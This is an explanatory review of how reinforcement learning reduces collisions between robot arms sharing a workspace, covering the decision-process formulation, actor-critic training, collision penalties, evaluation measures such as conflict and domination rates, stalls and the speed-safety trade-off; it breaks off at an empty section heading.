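# Collisions between robot arms sharing a workspace: how reinforcement learning reduces them and what that costs in efficiency

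## Robot arms that learn to work in the same space

A robot arm, also called a manipulator, is a chain of rigid links connected by motorised joints, with a gripper or tool at the end. Factories put several arms around one workpiece for welding, painting and assembly because arms working at the same time can finish sooner than one alone. A region that more than one arm can reach is a shared workspace, and inside it every arm is a moving obstacle for the others. One way to control such arms is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards movements that earn more. It is still unclear how much speed the arms lose when they also learn to avoid each other, and whether they have to lose any.

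Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *DAIR*, simulated two arms on opposite sides of a 100 cm by 70 cm table. The arms have to move a block through a sliding door in the middle of the table to a target on the other side. A spring shuts the door unless something holds it open, so one arm must hold the door while the other pushes the block through.

When the arms help each other, one slides the door back and holds it open until the block has passed. They can also interrupt each other, either because both reach for the block or because the arm at the door lets go too early and the door shuts in front of the block. They can collide, since both grippers have to come close to the same gap. They can also stall, which is less visible, because each arm stays back and the trial ends with no collision and the block unmoved. On jobs that one arm could do alone, training can also produce domination,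 where one arm does nearly all the work while the other stays idle. This avoids collisions too, but it loses the benefit of having a second arm.

How much the arms can work in parallel depends on how the job divides into sub-tasks, the parts that a single arm can do. *One-to-Two Acting* (2026) sorts sub-tasks into levels. Either arm can take any sub-task within a level, and the two can run in parallel, but a later level cannot start until the earlier ones finish. The door job is awkward to divide because opening must come before pushing, and holding must continue during the push. Simple transport can also be difficult to coordinate. In a task from *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), two separately controlled arms carry cubes across the whole width of a table, and both may enter the central space at once.

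The time saved by using a second arm is easy to calculate for one kind of job. Livnat, Lavi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Two Robotic Arms for Tight Assembly Performance Gains*, consider fitting one part into another, where only the parts' motion relative to each other matters and the arms can divide it freely. If one arm alone would need t₁ seconds for a stretch of the motion and the other t₂, the best split takes t₁t₂/(t₁ + t₂) seconds. For example, arms that would need 6 and 4 seconds alone take 2.4 seconds together, and two equally fast arms take half the time of one. Any pause or detour to avoid a collision reduces this gain.

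### Degrees of freedom

A degree of freedom is one independent way a machine can move. Each joint of an ordinary arm adds one, so six angles describe the posture of a six-joint arm. Arms commonly have six or seven degrees of freedom, according to *SRMP* (2025), a paper on a motion-planning library. Six is the minimum for placing a gripper at any position and orientation within a region, since each takes three numbers to describe. With a seventh joint, an arm may have infinitely many postures for the same gripper pose, as Lai, Go and colleagues note in *RoboBallet* (2025). It can sometimes use this freedom to move its elbow out of a neighbour's way while the gripper stays still.

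An arm's configuration space is the set of all its possible postures. Motion planning means finding a path through that space from the current posture to one that puts the gripper where it should be, while avoiding postures where the arm touches something. With several arms, the planner has to consider all their postures together, so two six-joint arms make a 12-dimensional problem, and the eight seven-joint arms in the work of Lai and colleagues make a 56-dimensional one.

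Each added joint multiplies the number of possible postures. If a planner tried just ten positions per joint, one six-joint arm would have a million postures, two would have a trillion, and the eight-arm cell, with 56 joints, would have 10⁵⁶. Practical planners instead sample postures at random and connect the collision-free ones into paths, but their run time still grows exponentially with the total number of degrees of freedom, according to *Learning a Decentralized Multi-arm Motion Planner* (Ha, Xu and Song, 2020).

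Planning is harder still because collisions depend on timing. *Diffusion-Guided Multi-Arm Motion Planning* (Parimi and Williams, 2025) defines a valid plan as one in which no arm touches itself, another arm or a fixed obstacle at any moment until the last arm arrives. Two arms may therefore pass through the same spot at different times. With eight arms, there are 28 pairs to check at each moment, and each pair involves many combinations of links.

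Researchers disagree about how many robots joint planning can practically handle. *Sampling-Based Multi-Modal Multi-Robot Multi-Goal Path Planning* (2025) says it is likely good enough for many industrial settings, which seldom use many more than four robots. Lai and colleagues put the limit for sampling-based methods at about two. Differences in scene clutter and planning time probably explain some of the disagreement. Lai and colleagues report that factories currently have people design the trajectories by hand, often over hundreds or thousands of hours, with interlocks that keep one arm waiting while another passes.

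### Central and decentralised control

A central controller receives the state of every arm and issues all the commands, so it can send one arm left because it is about to send the other right. However, this requires solving the large joint problem just described. A decentralised controller runs one policy per arm. A policy is the learned function that turns what an arm observes into its next movement. The problem for each policy is about the size of a single arm's, but the policy does not control the next movements of neighbouring arms and may not have information about them.

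Parimi and Williams plan for each arm as if it were alone, then look for the earliest collision between two of the plans and search for a way to repair that pair. This works because most collisions involve only two arms at a time. If the repaired plan collides with a third arm, the search continues.

In reinforcement learning, training and operation can each be centralised or decentralised. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes three combinations. Centralising both allows the closest coordination, but the number of combined moves grows rapidly as arms are added. With ten possible moves per arm, two arms have 100 combined moves and eight arms have 100 million. If both are decentralised, each arm learns separately with a method made for one robot. The most common arrangement is centralised training with decentralised operation. The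 learning algorithm may use information about every arm during training, but afterwards each arm's policy uses only that arm's observations.

Real systems do not always fit the labels. The network of Lai and colleagues is central, since it sets the speed of every joint of every arm ten times a second. Ha and colleagues give each arm a copy of the same policy, and that copy receives the states only of arms whose bases are within 85 cm. The door-task policies of Zhang and colleagues fall between the two, because each arm makes its own decisions with its own policy, but both policies receive the positions and speeds of both arms and all the objects.

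### The decision problem in mathematical form

Most of this work describes the task as a Markov decision process with several agents, here one per arm. Time runs in short steps, and the description has five main parts:

- The state s contains everything relevant about the scene: joint angles and speeds, object positions, and the goal.
- Each arm i has an action aᵢ. For Zhang and colleagues this is four numbers, three for the desired shift of the gripper and one for its fingers.
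- The transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) gives the probability of each next state s′ when the N arms act together.
- The reward Rᵢ is a number that arm i receives after each step. In cooperative tasks all arms usually receive the same one.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. Under the transition rule, the result of one arm's movement depends on what the other arms do in the same step.

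The sum of discounted rewards over a trial is the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training aims to find policies with the highest expected return, which is an average because both the transitions and the policies may involve chance. Discounting already penalizes slowness. With γ = 0.98, the value Zhang and colleagues use, a reward of 1 adds 0.67 to the return at the start of the trial if it arrives after 20 steps and 0.45 if it arrives after 40. A collision, however, lowers the return only if the reward function penalizes it, or if it delays or prevents success.

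The problem becomes far harder when an arm observes only part of the state. In the worst case, according to Amato, the time needed for an exact solution grows polynomially with the size of a fully observed problem, but essentially doubly exponentially when several agents must act on separate, partial observations. Nobody solves realistic arm problems exactly, and the learning methods below search for good policies without any guarantee of finding the best one.

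### How the policies learn

Actor-critic learning trains two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and letting the actor choose every later action. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the actor's choice in s′. It then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Over many updates, the estimates for earlier actions come to reflect later rewards. Holding the door, for example, earns no reward by itself, but it comes to have a high Q because a successful push often follows it.

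A replay buffer stores past steps as records of state, action, reward and next state. Training draws random batches from the buffer, so one movement of the arm can contribute to many updates. An algorithm that can learn from records of older policies is called "off-policy". With several arms, if one arm's critic does not take the other arms' actions as inputs, an old record reflects how those arms used to behave, which may be quite different from how they behave now.

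Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in both the door study and the work of Ha and colleagues, adds a bonus for variety. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, maximise the expected sum of

r + αH(π(· | s)),

where H is the entropy of the policy π, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, and the temperature α sets the weight of that spread against reward. The bonus keeps a policy from settling too early on one habit, for instance always sending the left arm to the door. The algorithm adjusts α automatically to keep the average entropy near a target, and it trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. The method remains in use on physical robots. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) applies it with one actor for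 an arm, another for its gripper, and a shared critic that runs only during training.

Hindsight experience replay helps a policy learn from sparse rewards, which come only when the goal is reached. An untrained policy may never get the block through the door, and then every record has the same reward and the critic can't learn which actions are better. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player who misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further right. The method stores the failed attempt a second time, with the goal moved to a place the object did reach, and recomputes the reward. Zhang and colleagues use four substituted goals for every original one. The substitution doesn't change the physical movements, so an attempt in which the arms collided can re-enter the replay buffer as a success.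 If the reward doesn't also penalize collisions, the critic won't learn to assign them a lower value.

### Four places where safety can enter

A designer who wants fewer collisions can intervene at four points.

| Where | Method | When it acts | Example in the door job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Collision penalty | Training | Subtract 1 whenever the grippers touch |
| Training loss | Regularisation | Training | Add a cost when both policies draw on the same object |
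| Network and its inputs | Representation | Training and operation | Supply the other arm's position relative to this gripper |
| Finished action | Run-time filter | Operation, sometimes also training | Stop the pushing arm if its next movement would hit the other |

How much a collision penalty changes the best behaviour depends on its size. With the earlier figures, if a route with one light knock takes 20 steps and a clean route takes 40, the faster route gains 0.22 in discounted reward. If the penalty reduces the return by less than that, the policy with the highest return includes the knock. A large enough penalty makes the clean route better. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) shows for entropy-maximising policies that, above some finite penalty, the best policy's most likely action matches the one it would choose under a strict safety constraint. That result applies to the best possible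 policy and gives little information about how training reaches it or what happens on the way.

Regularisation leaves the reward unchanged and adds a term to the training loss, the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises, to favour some solutions over others. Zhang and colleagues add a term that pushes the two arms' networks to focus on different objects, expecting that arms occupied with different objects will collide less often. The term does not measure distance or contact, and different objects can lie side by side, so its effect on safety depends on the layout of the job.

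Representation covers what information the network receives and how it combines that information. Penalizing collisions cannot teach an arm to avoid a neighbour that is missing from its network's inputs. How the network combines its inputs also matters, because a network that applies the same learned calculation to every pair of arms can reuse what it learned from one pair on another.

A run-time filter works on the policy's output. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) contrasts penalties, which guide learning away from unsafe actions, with shields, which block a dangerous action before the robot carries it out. A filter can also make a smaller correction. The one in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces another controller's command with its own, and its training penalises both broken safety limits and the squared difference between the two commands.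 A filter can stall the task if it halts one arm because the other is in the way and the other arm has no reason to move.

Designers often combine these methods. Lai and colleagues represent the scene as a graph of arms, tasks and obstacles. They penalise commands that would cause a collision and set an arm's joint speeds to zero for any step in which its command would cause one. This stop also operates in the training simulator, so the arms never collide there and the penalty applies to attempted collisions. The number of physical collisions in such a system would therefore be zero even if the policy had learned badly, and its failures would appear as blocked commands and lost time.

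## How conflict and efficiency are measured

Two arms in a shared workspace can collide or stall, or one can dominate the other. They can also come into conflict, even without touching, when one enters space the other needs and the other has to wait or swerve. A measure that detects one of these failures often misses the others.

### How a stall comes about

Collision avoidance can cause a stall even when it works as intended. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026) moved two six-joint arms with simulated springs. One spring pulls each gripper towards its goal. Others push the arms apart, connecting each of twelve points on one arm to each of twelve points on the other. The arms' movements follow from these forces. The researchers chose the strength of the springs by experiment, so the controller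 is not learned.

In one test, each arm had to carry a block along a straight line, and the two lines crossed. Near the crossing, the pull towards the goal and the push away from the other arm cancelled out. Both arms stopped soon after 25 seconds and still had not finished at 150 seconds.

To detect such a balance, the controller adds up the sizes of the forces fᵢ on an arm and subtracts the size of their combined force:

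ρ = Σ‖fᵢ‖ − ‖Σfᵢ‖

If all the forces point the same way, ρ is zero. If a 20-newton pull opposes a 20-newton push, ρ is 40 newtons. The controller treats any value above 4 newtons as a stall, so it can react before the arms stop. For example, a 20-newton pull against a 3-newton push gives a ρ of 6 newtons.

The controller then gives one arm priority. That arm moves toward its goal and ignores the other, which stops pursuing its own goal and only avoids the first arm. An arm gets priority if it is within 6 cm of its target, or if it is grasping or releasing a block close to another arm. Otherwise the controller picks an arm at random, favouring those that have had priority less often. With this rule, the controller detected the stall at about 11 seconds and both arms completed the task.

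Gafur, Kanagalingam and Ruskowski (2021), in *Dynamic collision avoidance for multiple robotic manipulators*, reached the same conclusion with another controller that does not learn. Avoiding collisions alone did not prevent deadlocks, so they added a separate method for detecting and resolving them. A similar balance can form in a learned policy between the reward an arm expects for advancing and the penalty it expects for a collision.

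*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes deadlock, a stalemate over something both robots need, from livelock, in which the robots stay active but make no progress. Two arms are in livelock if each retreats to let the other pass and both then return, and a test that detects only motionless arms would miss this.

### The usual measures

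Zhang and colleagues defined conflict rate, domination rate and finish steps for the 2021 study that includes the door job. The other measures below are common in the field.

| Measure | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict rate | steps with ‖p₁ − p₂‖ < d ÷ all steps | Lower |
| Collision rate | trials with at least one collision ÷ all trials | Lower |
| Success rate | trials that reach the goal in time ÷ all trials | Higher |
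| Domination rate | max(m₁, m₂) ÷ (m₁ + m₂) | Close to 50% |
| Finish steps | mean steps to completion, over successful trials | Lower |
| Mean path length | mean of Σₜ Σᵢ ‖qᵢ(t+1) − qᵢ(t)‖, over successful trials | Lower |

Here p₁ and p₂ are the positions of the two grippers, and d is a threshold distance. m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of steps in which each arm handles an object, and qᵢ(t) is the list of joint angles of arm i at step t.

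### What the safety measures miss

Conflict rate depends heavily on the threshold distance d, and Zhang and colleagues give no value for it. Two grippers that pass 10 cm apart count as in conflict if the threshold is 12 cm, but not if it is 8 cm. Readers can therefore use the percentages to rank the methods within the study, but can't compare them with conflict rates measured elsewhere.

The formula also covers only the grippers, so it misses a collision between two elbows when the grippers are half a metre apart. Measuring the distance between whole arms avoids this problem. *One for All, All for One* (2026) approximates each link of an arm with four spheres and measures the gaps between spheres. In *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu simulate a space robot with two arms and record a collision whenever any two links come within 2 cm, so their "collisions" include near misses.

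Some tasks require the arms to be close together. Zhang and colleagues did not compute a conflict rate for a task in which two arms lift a heavy bar, because the grippers have to end up near each other. *BiCoord* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a set of two-arm test tasks, uses gripper distance as a measure of cooperation. It divides the distance at each step by the starting distance and averages the results, and a lower average means that the task needs closer teamwork. The same short distance could therefore count against a policy in one study and be evidence of a demanding task in another.

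Collision rate has a different weakness, since a light touch counts as much as a crash, and one contact in a trial counts as much as ten. Ha and colleagues end each trial at the first collision, so their trials never contain more than one.

A conflict rate per step is not comparable with a rate per trial. Suppose that conflicts occur in 5% of all steps across 100 trials of 100 steps each, which is 500 steps. The share of trials with a conflict would be 5% if those steps filled five whole trials, but 100% if every trial had five of them.

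Trial length also matters. If each step carries an independent chance p of a collision, the chance of at least one in T steps is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

If each step has an independent 0.001 chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is about 10% over 100 steps and 39% over 500. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu point out this effect of trial length in their own comparison of soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's recent attempts. Collisions occurred in 4.2% of trials with soft actor-critic and 6.4% with PPO, but a typical trial lasted 123 steps with soft actor-critic and 569 with PPO. Dividing the collision rates by these trial lengths gives roughly 0.34 colliding trials per 1,000 steps for soft actor-critic and 0.11 for PPO, which reverses the ranking. PPO's lower rate is not much of an achievement, because its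 arms mostly hovered near their targets and completed only 7.4% of trials.

### What the efficiency measures miss

A domination rate of 50% means that both arms handled objects for the same amount of time, but they may have taken turns, with one always waiting for the other. An arm that fumbles with a block also counts as busy. Peng and colleagues measure parallel work more directly, as the share of steps in which both arms are moving or have their grippers closed. In the example movements of RoboTwin 2.0, an earlier set of two-arm tasks, that share is only 26%. An uneven split can also suit the job, for instance when one arm only needs to hold a door briefly. *DuoBench* (2026) therefore includes a category of tasks that test whether policies balance the use of both arms or let one dominate unintentionally.

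Success rates depend on what counts as success. Ha and colleagues require every arm to be within 2 cm and 0.1 radians of its target at the same moment, within 500 steps and without any collision. Zhang and colleagues count a door trial as successful if the block reaches its goal, whatever the arms did on the way. If success excludes collisions, the share of unfinished trials is simple to calculate:

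unfinished = 1 − success rate − collision rate.

*NeHMO* (Chen, Kingston and Qureshi, 2026), for example, reports 92% success and 2% collisions in a two-arm test, so the other 6% of trials neither succeeded nor collided. Some of these may have stalled, but others may only have been slow. Subtracting successes and collisions from the total does not work for the space robot, because a trial there can include a near miss and still succeed.

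A policy can earn a high reward without succeeding at its task, so reward cannot replace success rate as a measure. The PPO policies of Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu earned a typical return of 1,424, against 347 for soft actor-critic, because they kept collecting small rewards for hovering near the targets. They also moved more slowly and accelerated less, which could be mistaken for careful motion if the success rate were not reported.

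Researchers usually average finish steps and path length over successful trials only, because a trial that never finishes has no value for either. This leaves out the hard trials. In one two-arm test in *Coordinated Motion Planning for Multi-Arm Systems via Iterative LQ Games* (Kim, Ren and colleagues, 2026), an older planner called CHOMP had the shortest paths, at 9.1 radians against 12.4 for the paper's own planner. But CHOMP solved only 36% of the trials, compared with 90.8% for the paper's planner, so its average probably came from easier ones. In one task of Peng and colleagues, a policy that succeeded in 4 of 100 trials averaged 228 steps over those four, while another that succeeded in 92 of 100 averaged 256.

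Researchers can help keep failed trials from distorting efficiency comparisons by comparing path lengths only on trials that every method solved, or by counting each failed trial as taking the full time limit. A count of steps doesn't measure elapsed time, and it leaves out the time a planner spends computing before the arms move. *RoboEval* (2025) records both the number of control steps and the duration in seconds.

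### Three invented policies

An invented example shows why no single number is enough. Three policies each attempt the same 100 trials, with a limit of 100 steps per trial. Success here means finishing without a collision.

| | Fast | Careful | One arm idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Collision rate | 30% | 2% | 0% |
| Unfinished | 0% | 8% | 5% |
| Conflict rate | 12% | 4% | 0% |
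| Domination rate | 52% | 55% | 100% |
| Finish steps | 30 | 50 | 80 |

The idle-arm policy has the best success, collision and conflict rates, but it leaves one arm unused. The fast policy finishes in the fewest steps and has the best domination rate, but nearly a third of its trials end in a collision. The careful policy is not the best on any measure, yet a factory may well prefer it.

That choice depends on how much time a collision wastes. Suppose collisions happen halfway through a normal run and unfinished trials use all 100 steps. Counting this lost time, the fast policy needs about 36 steps per success, the careful one 59 and the idle-arm one 85. If each collision also adds R steps for repairs and restarting, the fast policy needs the fewest steps per success when R is below about 57, the careful one when R is between about 57 and 1,160, and the idle-arm one when R is higher.

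Zhang and colleagues also warn that their measures make sense only when read together. *Situation Aware Locomotion for Dual Mobile Cobots in Shared Environments* (2026) reports a similar trade-off between speed and avoiding conflict for two mobile robots sharing a narrow aisle. Robots that ignored each other reached their goals quickly but came into conflict in every trial. A fixed order of priority removed the conflicts, but the trials ran out of time. Priority ended the stall between the spring-driven arms, where it was temporary and could switch from one arm to the other, but a permanent priority rule can cause its own delays.

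### When safety costs efficiency

A Pareto improvement makes at least one measure better and none worse. With collision rate c and completion time τ, policy A is a Pareto improvement on policy B if

c_A ≤ c_B and τ_A ≤ τ_B,

and at least one of the two is strictly smaller. To find out whether a set of policies has a trade-off, first remove every policy on which another is a Pareto improvement. If the remaining policies differ in collision rate, there is a trade-off, because each safer one is also slower. If they do not differ, the safest policy is also the fastest.

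The answer depends on which policies are in the set. In the invented example, all three remain, so greater safety takes more time. A fourth policy with 90% success, 2% collisions and 40 finish steps would be a Pareto improvement on the careful one, but it would still be slower than the fast policy, so a smaller trade-off would remain. A new training method that reduces both collisions and time therefore shows that the old policy could be improved on both measures, but a trade-off may still exist among the best possible policies.

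Success must also be measured, or a policy could seem to improve by leaving hard trials unfinished. Small differences call for caution too, because training the same method again with different random numbers gives a different policy. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu trained each algorithm five times, and the 95% intervals for the collision rates still overlap, at 3.0–5.0% and 3.8–9.0%.

### Crowding and team size

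Results also depend on how much the areas the arms can reach overlap. Ha and colleagues model each arm's reach as a hemisphere around its base. For each arm, they calculate what share of this volume other arms can also reach, and they use the largest share as the difficulty of the task. Up to 35% is easy, 35–45% is medium and 45–50% is hard. They use the largest share rather than the average because the task fails if any one arm fails. Parimi and Williams adopted a version of this measure based on pairs of arms.

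For two equal arms with reach R and bases a distance s apart, the overlap is

1 − 3s/(4R) + s³/(16R³).

If the arms reach 85 cm, a task is easy when the bases are more than about 79 cm apart, and hard when they are roughly 59 to 66 cm apart.

Arms with overlapping workspaces may have no reason to enter the shared area at the same time. Chen and colleagues placed two arms 60 cm apart and gave them random starts and goals. A planner that ignored the other arm succeeded in 66% of trials, so a success rate on that test is hard to interpret without this baseline. Kim and colleagues instead kept only trials in which moving straight to the goal would cause a collision.

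Zhang, Faris and colleagues calculated the chance that straight paths would cross when each robot moves a random block to a random place in a grid. It was 28.4% for two robots and 61.2% for three. By describing the second figure as a probability of getting stuck, they assume that every crossing causes a deadlock. They did not measure how often robots stalled.

Larger teams fail more often even if each arm is just as reliable. If every arm succeeds independently with probability q, all N arms succeed with probability qᴺ. Ha and colleagues use q = 0.98 as an example, which gives 96% for two arms and 82% for ten. Their policy succeeded in 98.8% of one-arm tasks, so the formula predicts 97.6% for two arms and 90.8% for eight. They measured 94.3% and 90.9%.

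The match is rough because failures are not independent. An arm working alone has no neighbour to hit, and one collision stops two arms at once. Risk could also grow with the number of pairs. If each of the 45 pairs in a ten-arm team avoided failure with probability 0.98, the team would succeed only 40% of the time. The measured success rate for ten arms was 90.5%, possibly because each arm had only a few close neighbours.

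Taking the Nth root of the success rate of a team of N arms makes different team sizes easier to compare. For ten arms, a team success rate of 90.5% corresponds to about 99% per arm, almost the same as the 98.8% for one arm alone.

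## Penalties and limits on collisions during training

The most direct way to make arms collide less is to change their reward during training. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward when the arms touch or come close, or set a limit on how often they may collide and let the training algorithm work out how much to subtract. The designer has to choose the size of the penalty or the limit, and a bad choice can leave the arms colliding or stop them from working at all.

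### Forms of penalty

The simplest penalty is a fixed charge c at each step in which there is contact:

reward = task reward − c · [1 if in contact, 0 if not]

If a fixed penalty applies at every time step of contact, a long scrape is penalised more than a brief knock. But the penalty is zero until the arms touch, so an arm that passes 1 mm from its neighbour gets the same reward as one that passes half a metre away. Since discounting favours early success, the best policy takes the shortest path that avoids contact.

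Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested a contact penalty on a single simulated arm reaching past two pillars. The policy did not observe the pillars, but they stood in almost the same place in every trial, so it could learn where they were. With a penalty of 0.2 per step of contact, the smallest gap between the gripper and the pillars averaged 9.6 mm.

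A smooth charge starts before contact and grows as the gap d shrinks. For their space robot with two arms, Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu subtract

0.5 · (1 − tanh(30d / 0.02)) if d is below 0.02 m, and nothing otherwise.

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the penalty is 0.5 at contact and shrinks with distance. The factor of 30 makes it shrink quickly, to 0.047 at 1 mm and 0.0025 at 2 mm. Most of the gaps below 2 cm, which the study counts as collisions, therefore carry almost no penalty.

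Hao's second reward adds a much wider charge, called an artificial potential field:

1.5 · ((0.08 − d) / 0.08)² if d is below 0.08 m, and nothing otherwise.

The two reward functions have different scales, so the table gives each charge as a share of its value at contact.

| Gap | Space robot | Hao's field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 mm | 9% | 98% |
| 2 mm | 0.5% | 95% |
| 1 cm | 0% | 77% |
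| 4 cm | 0% | 25% |
| 8 cm | 0% | 0% |

With soft actor-critic, the space robot succeeded in 78.6% of trials and collided in 4.2%. On targets near the edge of the arms' reach, where it had never trained, it succeeded in only 68.6% and collided in 7.4%. Fallahiarezoodar and Zhu didn't train a policy without the penalty, so the number of collisions it prevented is unknown.

It may not have been many, because the penalty is small compared with the reward of 300 for finishing. With the discount factor of 0.97, finishing after 113 steps instead of 123 raises the return at the start of the trial by about 2.5. Ten steps of full contact, beginning at step 50, lower it by about 1. Pushing through the contact would therefore raise the return if it saved ten steps, at least before counting the smaller rewards collected along the way.

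The same reward function subtracts 0.1 for every step in which one arm has finished and the other has not. This penalty discourages domination, because a policy that neglects one arm keeps accumulating it. In trials where both arms finished, they did so about 8 steps apart with soft actor-critic and about 77 steps apart with PPO. An 8-step lag adds a penalty of 0.8 before discounting, which is more than the penalty for a full step of contact. The reward function therefore creates a stronger incentive to speed up the slower arm than to avoid a brief touch.

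Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SimDuoReal*, scale the reward down instead of subtracting from it. They trained two seven-joint arms with multi-fingered hands to move objects to given positions, and they multiply the whole reward by

f = m + (1 − m)(1 − e^(wd)),

where d is the smallest distance between points on the two arms and hands, m is a number between 0 and 1, and w is negative. The factor is m at contact and approaches 1 as the arms separate. With m = 0.2 and w = −50 per metre, values chosen here only for illustration, it would be 0.2 at contact, 0.51 at 1 cm and 0.93 at 5 cm.

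Multiplying by a positive factor keeps a positive reward positive, so progress next to the other arm is still rewarded more than no progress. This suits tasks where the hands have to come close to pass an object. However, the factor also shrinks the reward's penalty for joint speed. When the arms move without making progress, the total reward is negative, and moving closer together makes it less negative.

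On real hardware, the policy succeeded in 61 of 80 trials across four tasks: scanning a barcode, inserting a peg, sweeping with a brush and dustpan, and stirring a pan. It succeeded in 85.0% of simulated barcode-scanning trials. Yan and colleagues also tested a set of policies without direct handover, in which one hand put the object down in the shared area and the other picked it up. These policies succeeded in 60.4% of trials, and adding a handover policy raised the figure to 79.4% with almost no change in completion time. Keeping the hands apart at all times would therefore have made this robot much less successful. Yan and colleagues report neither collision counts nor a run without the factor, so its effect on safety is unknown.

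A designer can also end the training trial at the first contact, as Ha and colleagues do. The arms then lose the reward they would have received in the rest of the trial, so a collision penalizes them more when they were likely to succeed soon. Yan and colleagues end a trial when a hand drops the object or moves outside its workspace limits.

Ending the trial after a collision can encourage collisions if the arm is penalized at every step. In Hao's preliminary runs with one arm, collisions ended the trial, and policies trained without the potential field collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The step penalties probably explain this, although Hao did not test it. Under the final study's penalties, an arm that stays 30 cm from its goal for all 100 steps receives a total discounted penalty of about 22. An arm that hits a pillar on its first step, ending the trial, receives about 0.55. Until the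 arm has learned to reach the goal, crashing therefore brings a smaller penalty. In the main experiments, Hao let the trial continue after a collision.

### What a wider gap costs a single arm

As an alternative to the potential field, Hao tried raising the fixed penalty. The policies in the next table were all trained with pillars of 30 mm radius and then tested with thicker ones. Safe success means reaching the goal without a collision.

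| Penalty | Average smallest gap | Safe success, 30 mm | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Fixed charge of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Fixed charge of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Charge of 0.2 plus field | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Making the fixed penalty 25 times as large changed almost nothing, and making it 50 times as large helped only some of the training runs. At the largest radius, 2 of the 10 runs with the 50-fold penalty kept a safe success rate of at least 50%, compared with all 30 runs that used the field. A larger fixed penalty is still the same for a gap of 1 mm as for a gap of 10 cm.

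The field lengthened the average path by about 19%, from 0.48 to 0.57 m. At the end of training, arms with the field reached the goal in 93.5% of trials, compared with 99.0% for arms without it. When Hao doubled the field's weight, the arms never learned to reach the goal properly in 3 of 10 runs.

This wider gap did not clearly improve safe success on the pillars used in training, since the difference between 94.3% and 92.5% is within the noise. It helped only when the pillars were thicker than expected. However, the field did make training safer. The typical run had no further collisions in its tests from 15,000 steps onwards, compared with 127,500 steps without the field.

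Keeping a gap is more important for two arms in a shared workspace than for one arm among pillars, because a neighbouring arm's next position is less certain than a pillar's. It would probably also reduce efficiency more, since an arm that detours away from its neighbour may get in the way of something else.

### Why a penalty can make arms stand still

Suppose an arm can either attempt its sub-task or stand still. An attempt ends in success, worth r, or in a collision, which costs c. If the chance of a collision is p, the attempt is worth on average

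(1 − p)r − pc.

Standing still is worth zero. Trying is therefore better only if

p < r / (r + c).

With a reward of 1 for success, the highest acceptable chance of a collision depends on the penalty as follows:

| Collision penalty c | Trying pays if p is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 5% |

A penalty of 20 may be reasonable for a trained policy that collides in 2% of its attempts but too high for an untrained policy, which may collide in 30%. If an attempt without a collision earns 1, even a penalty of 5 gives the untrained policy an average reward of −0.8 per attempt, so it learns to stand still. The training data then contain few new attempts, and the policy has little chance to learn that careful attempts would earn more. With a 2% collision rate and the same penalty, they would average 0.88. Further training doesn't easily correct this behavior, and some arms trained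 with a shared reward have ended up standing still.

The calculation treats the attempt as a single decision, although a real arm can slow down, wait or take a detour. It assumes that every attempt ends in either success or a collision. It also ignores time, which can move the threshold in either direction.

Discounting usually lowers the threshold, because a collision tends to come earlier than success would have. With a discount factor of 0.98, success at step 40 and a collision at step 20, the threshold for a penalty of 5 falls from 17% to 12%. A charge for wasted time raises it. If standing still costs K more than making an attempt, trying pays when

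p < (r + K) / (r + c).

For r = 1, c = 20 and K = 1, the limit rises from 5% to 9.5%. The time charge gets the arm moving again by making riskier attempts worthwhile, which reduces the safety that the penalty was meant to provide.

With two arms, p also falls if only one of them stands still. The collision penalty then produces domination if the other arm can do the whole job alone, or a stall if the job needs both, as the door job does.

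A penalty also has no effect until the policy has experienced the penalised event. *MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) trained a single arm to push, pick up and turn objects, starting from ten demonstrations per task. With an earlier method, MoDem, the real robot moved so forcefully that it triggered a safety fault within its first two exploratory attempts to push a block up a slope. In simulation, Lancaster and colleagues added a penalty for high joint torque and varied its size over three orders of magnitude. The penalty could reduce torque later in training, but a large spike remained at the start. On the hardest task, turning a bottle upright in the hand, learning stalled completely.

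Changing how the arm explored did reduce the early violations. Lancaster and colleagues kept its first movements close to the demonstrations and gradually handed control to the learned planner. They also gave lower scores to actions on which several separately trained value estimates disagreed. These results come from one arm and concern force and torque, but the delay would also affect two arms, because a fixed penalty for contact gives the policy no information until a pair of links has touched.

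### A limit instead of a fixed penalty

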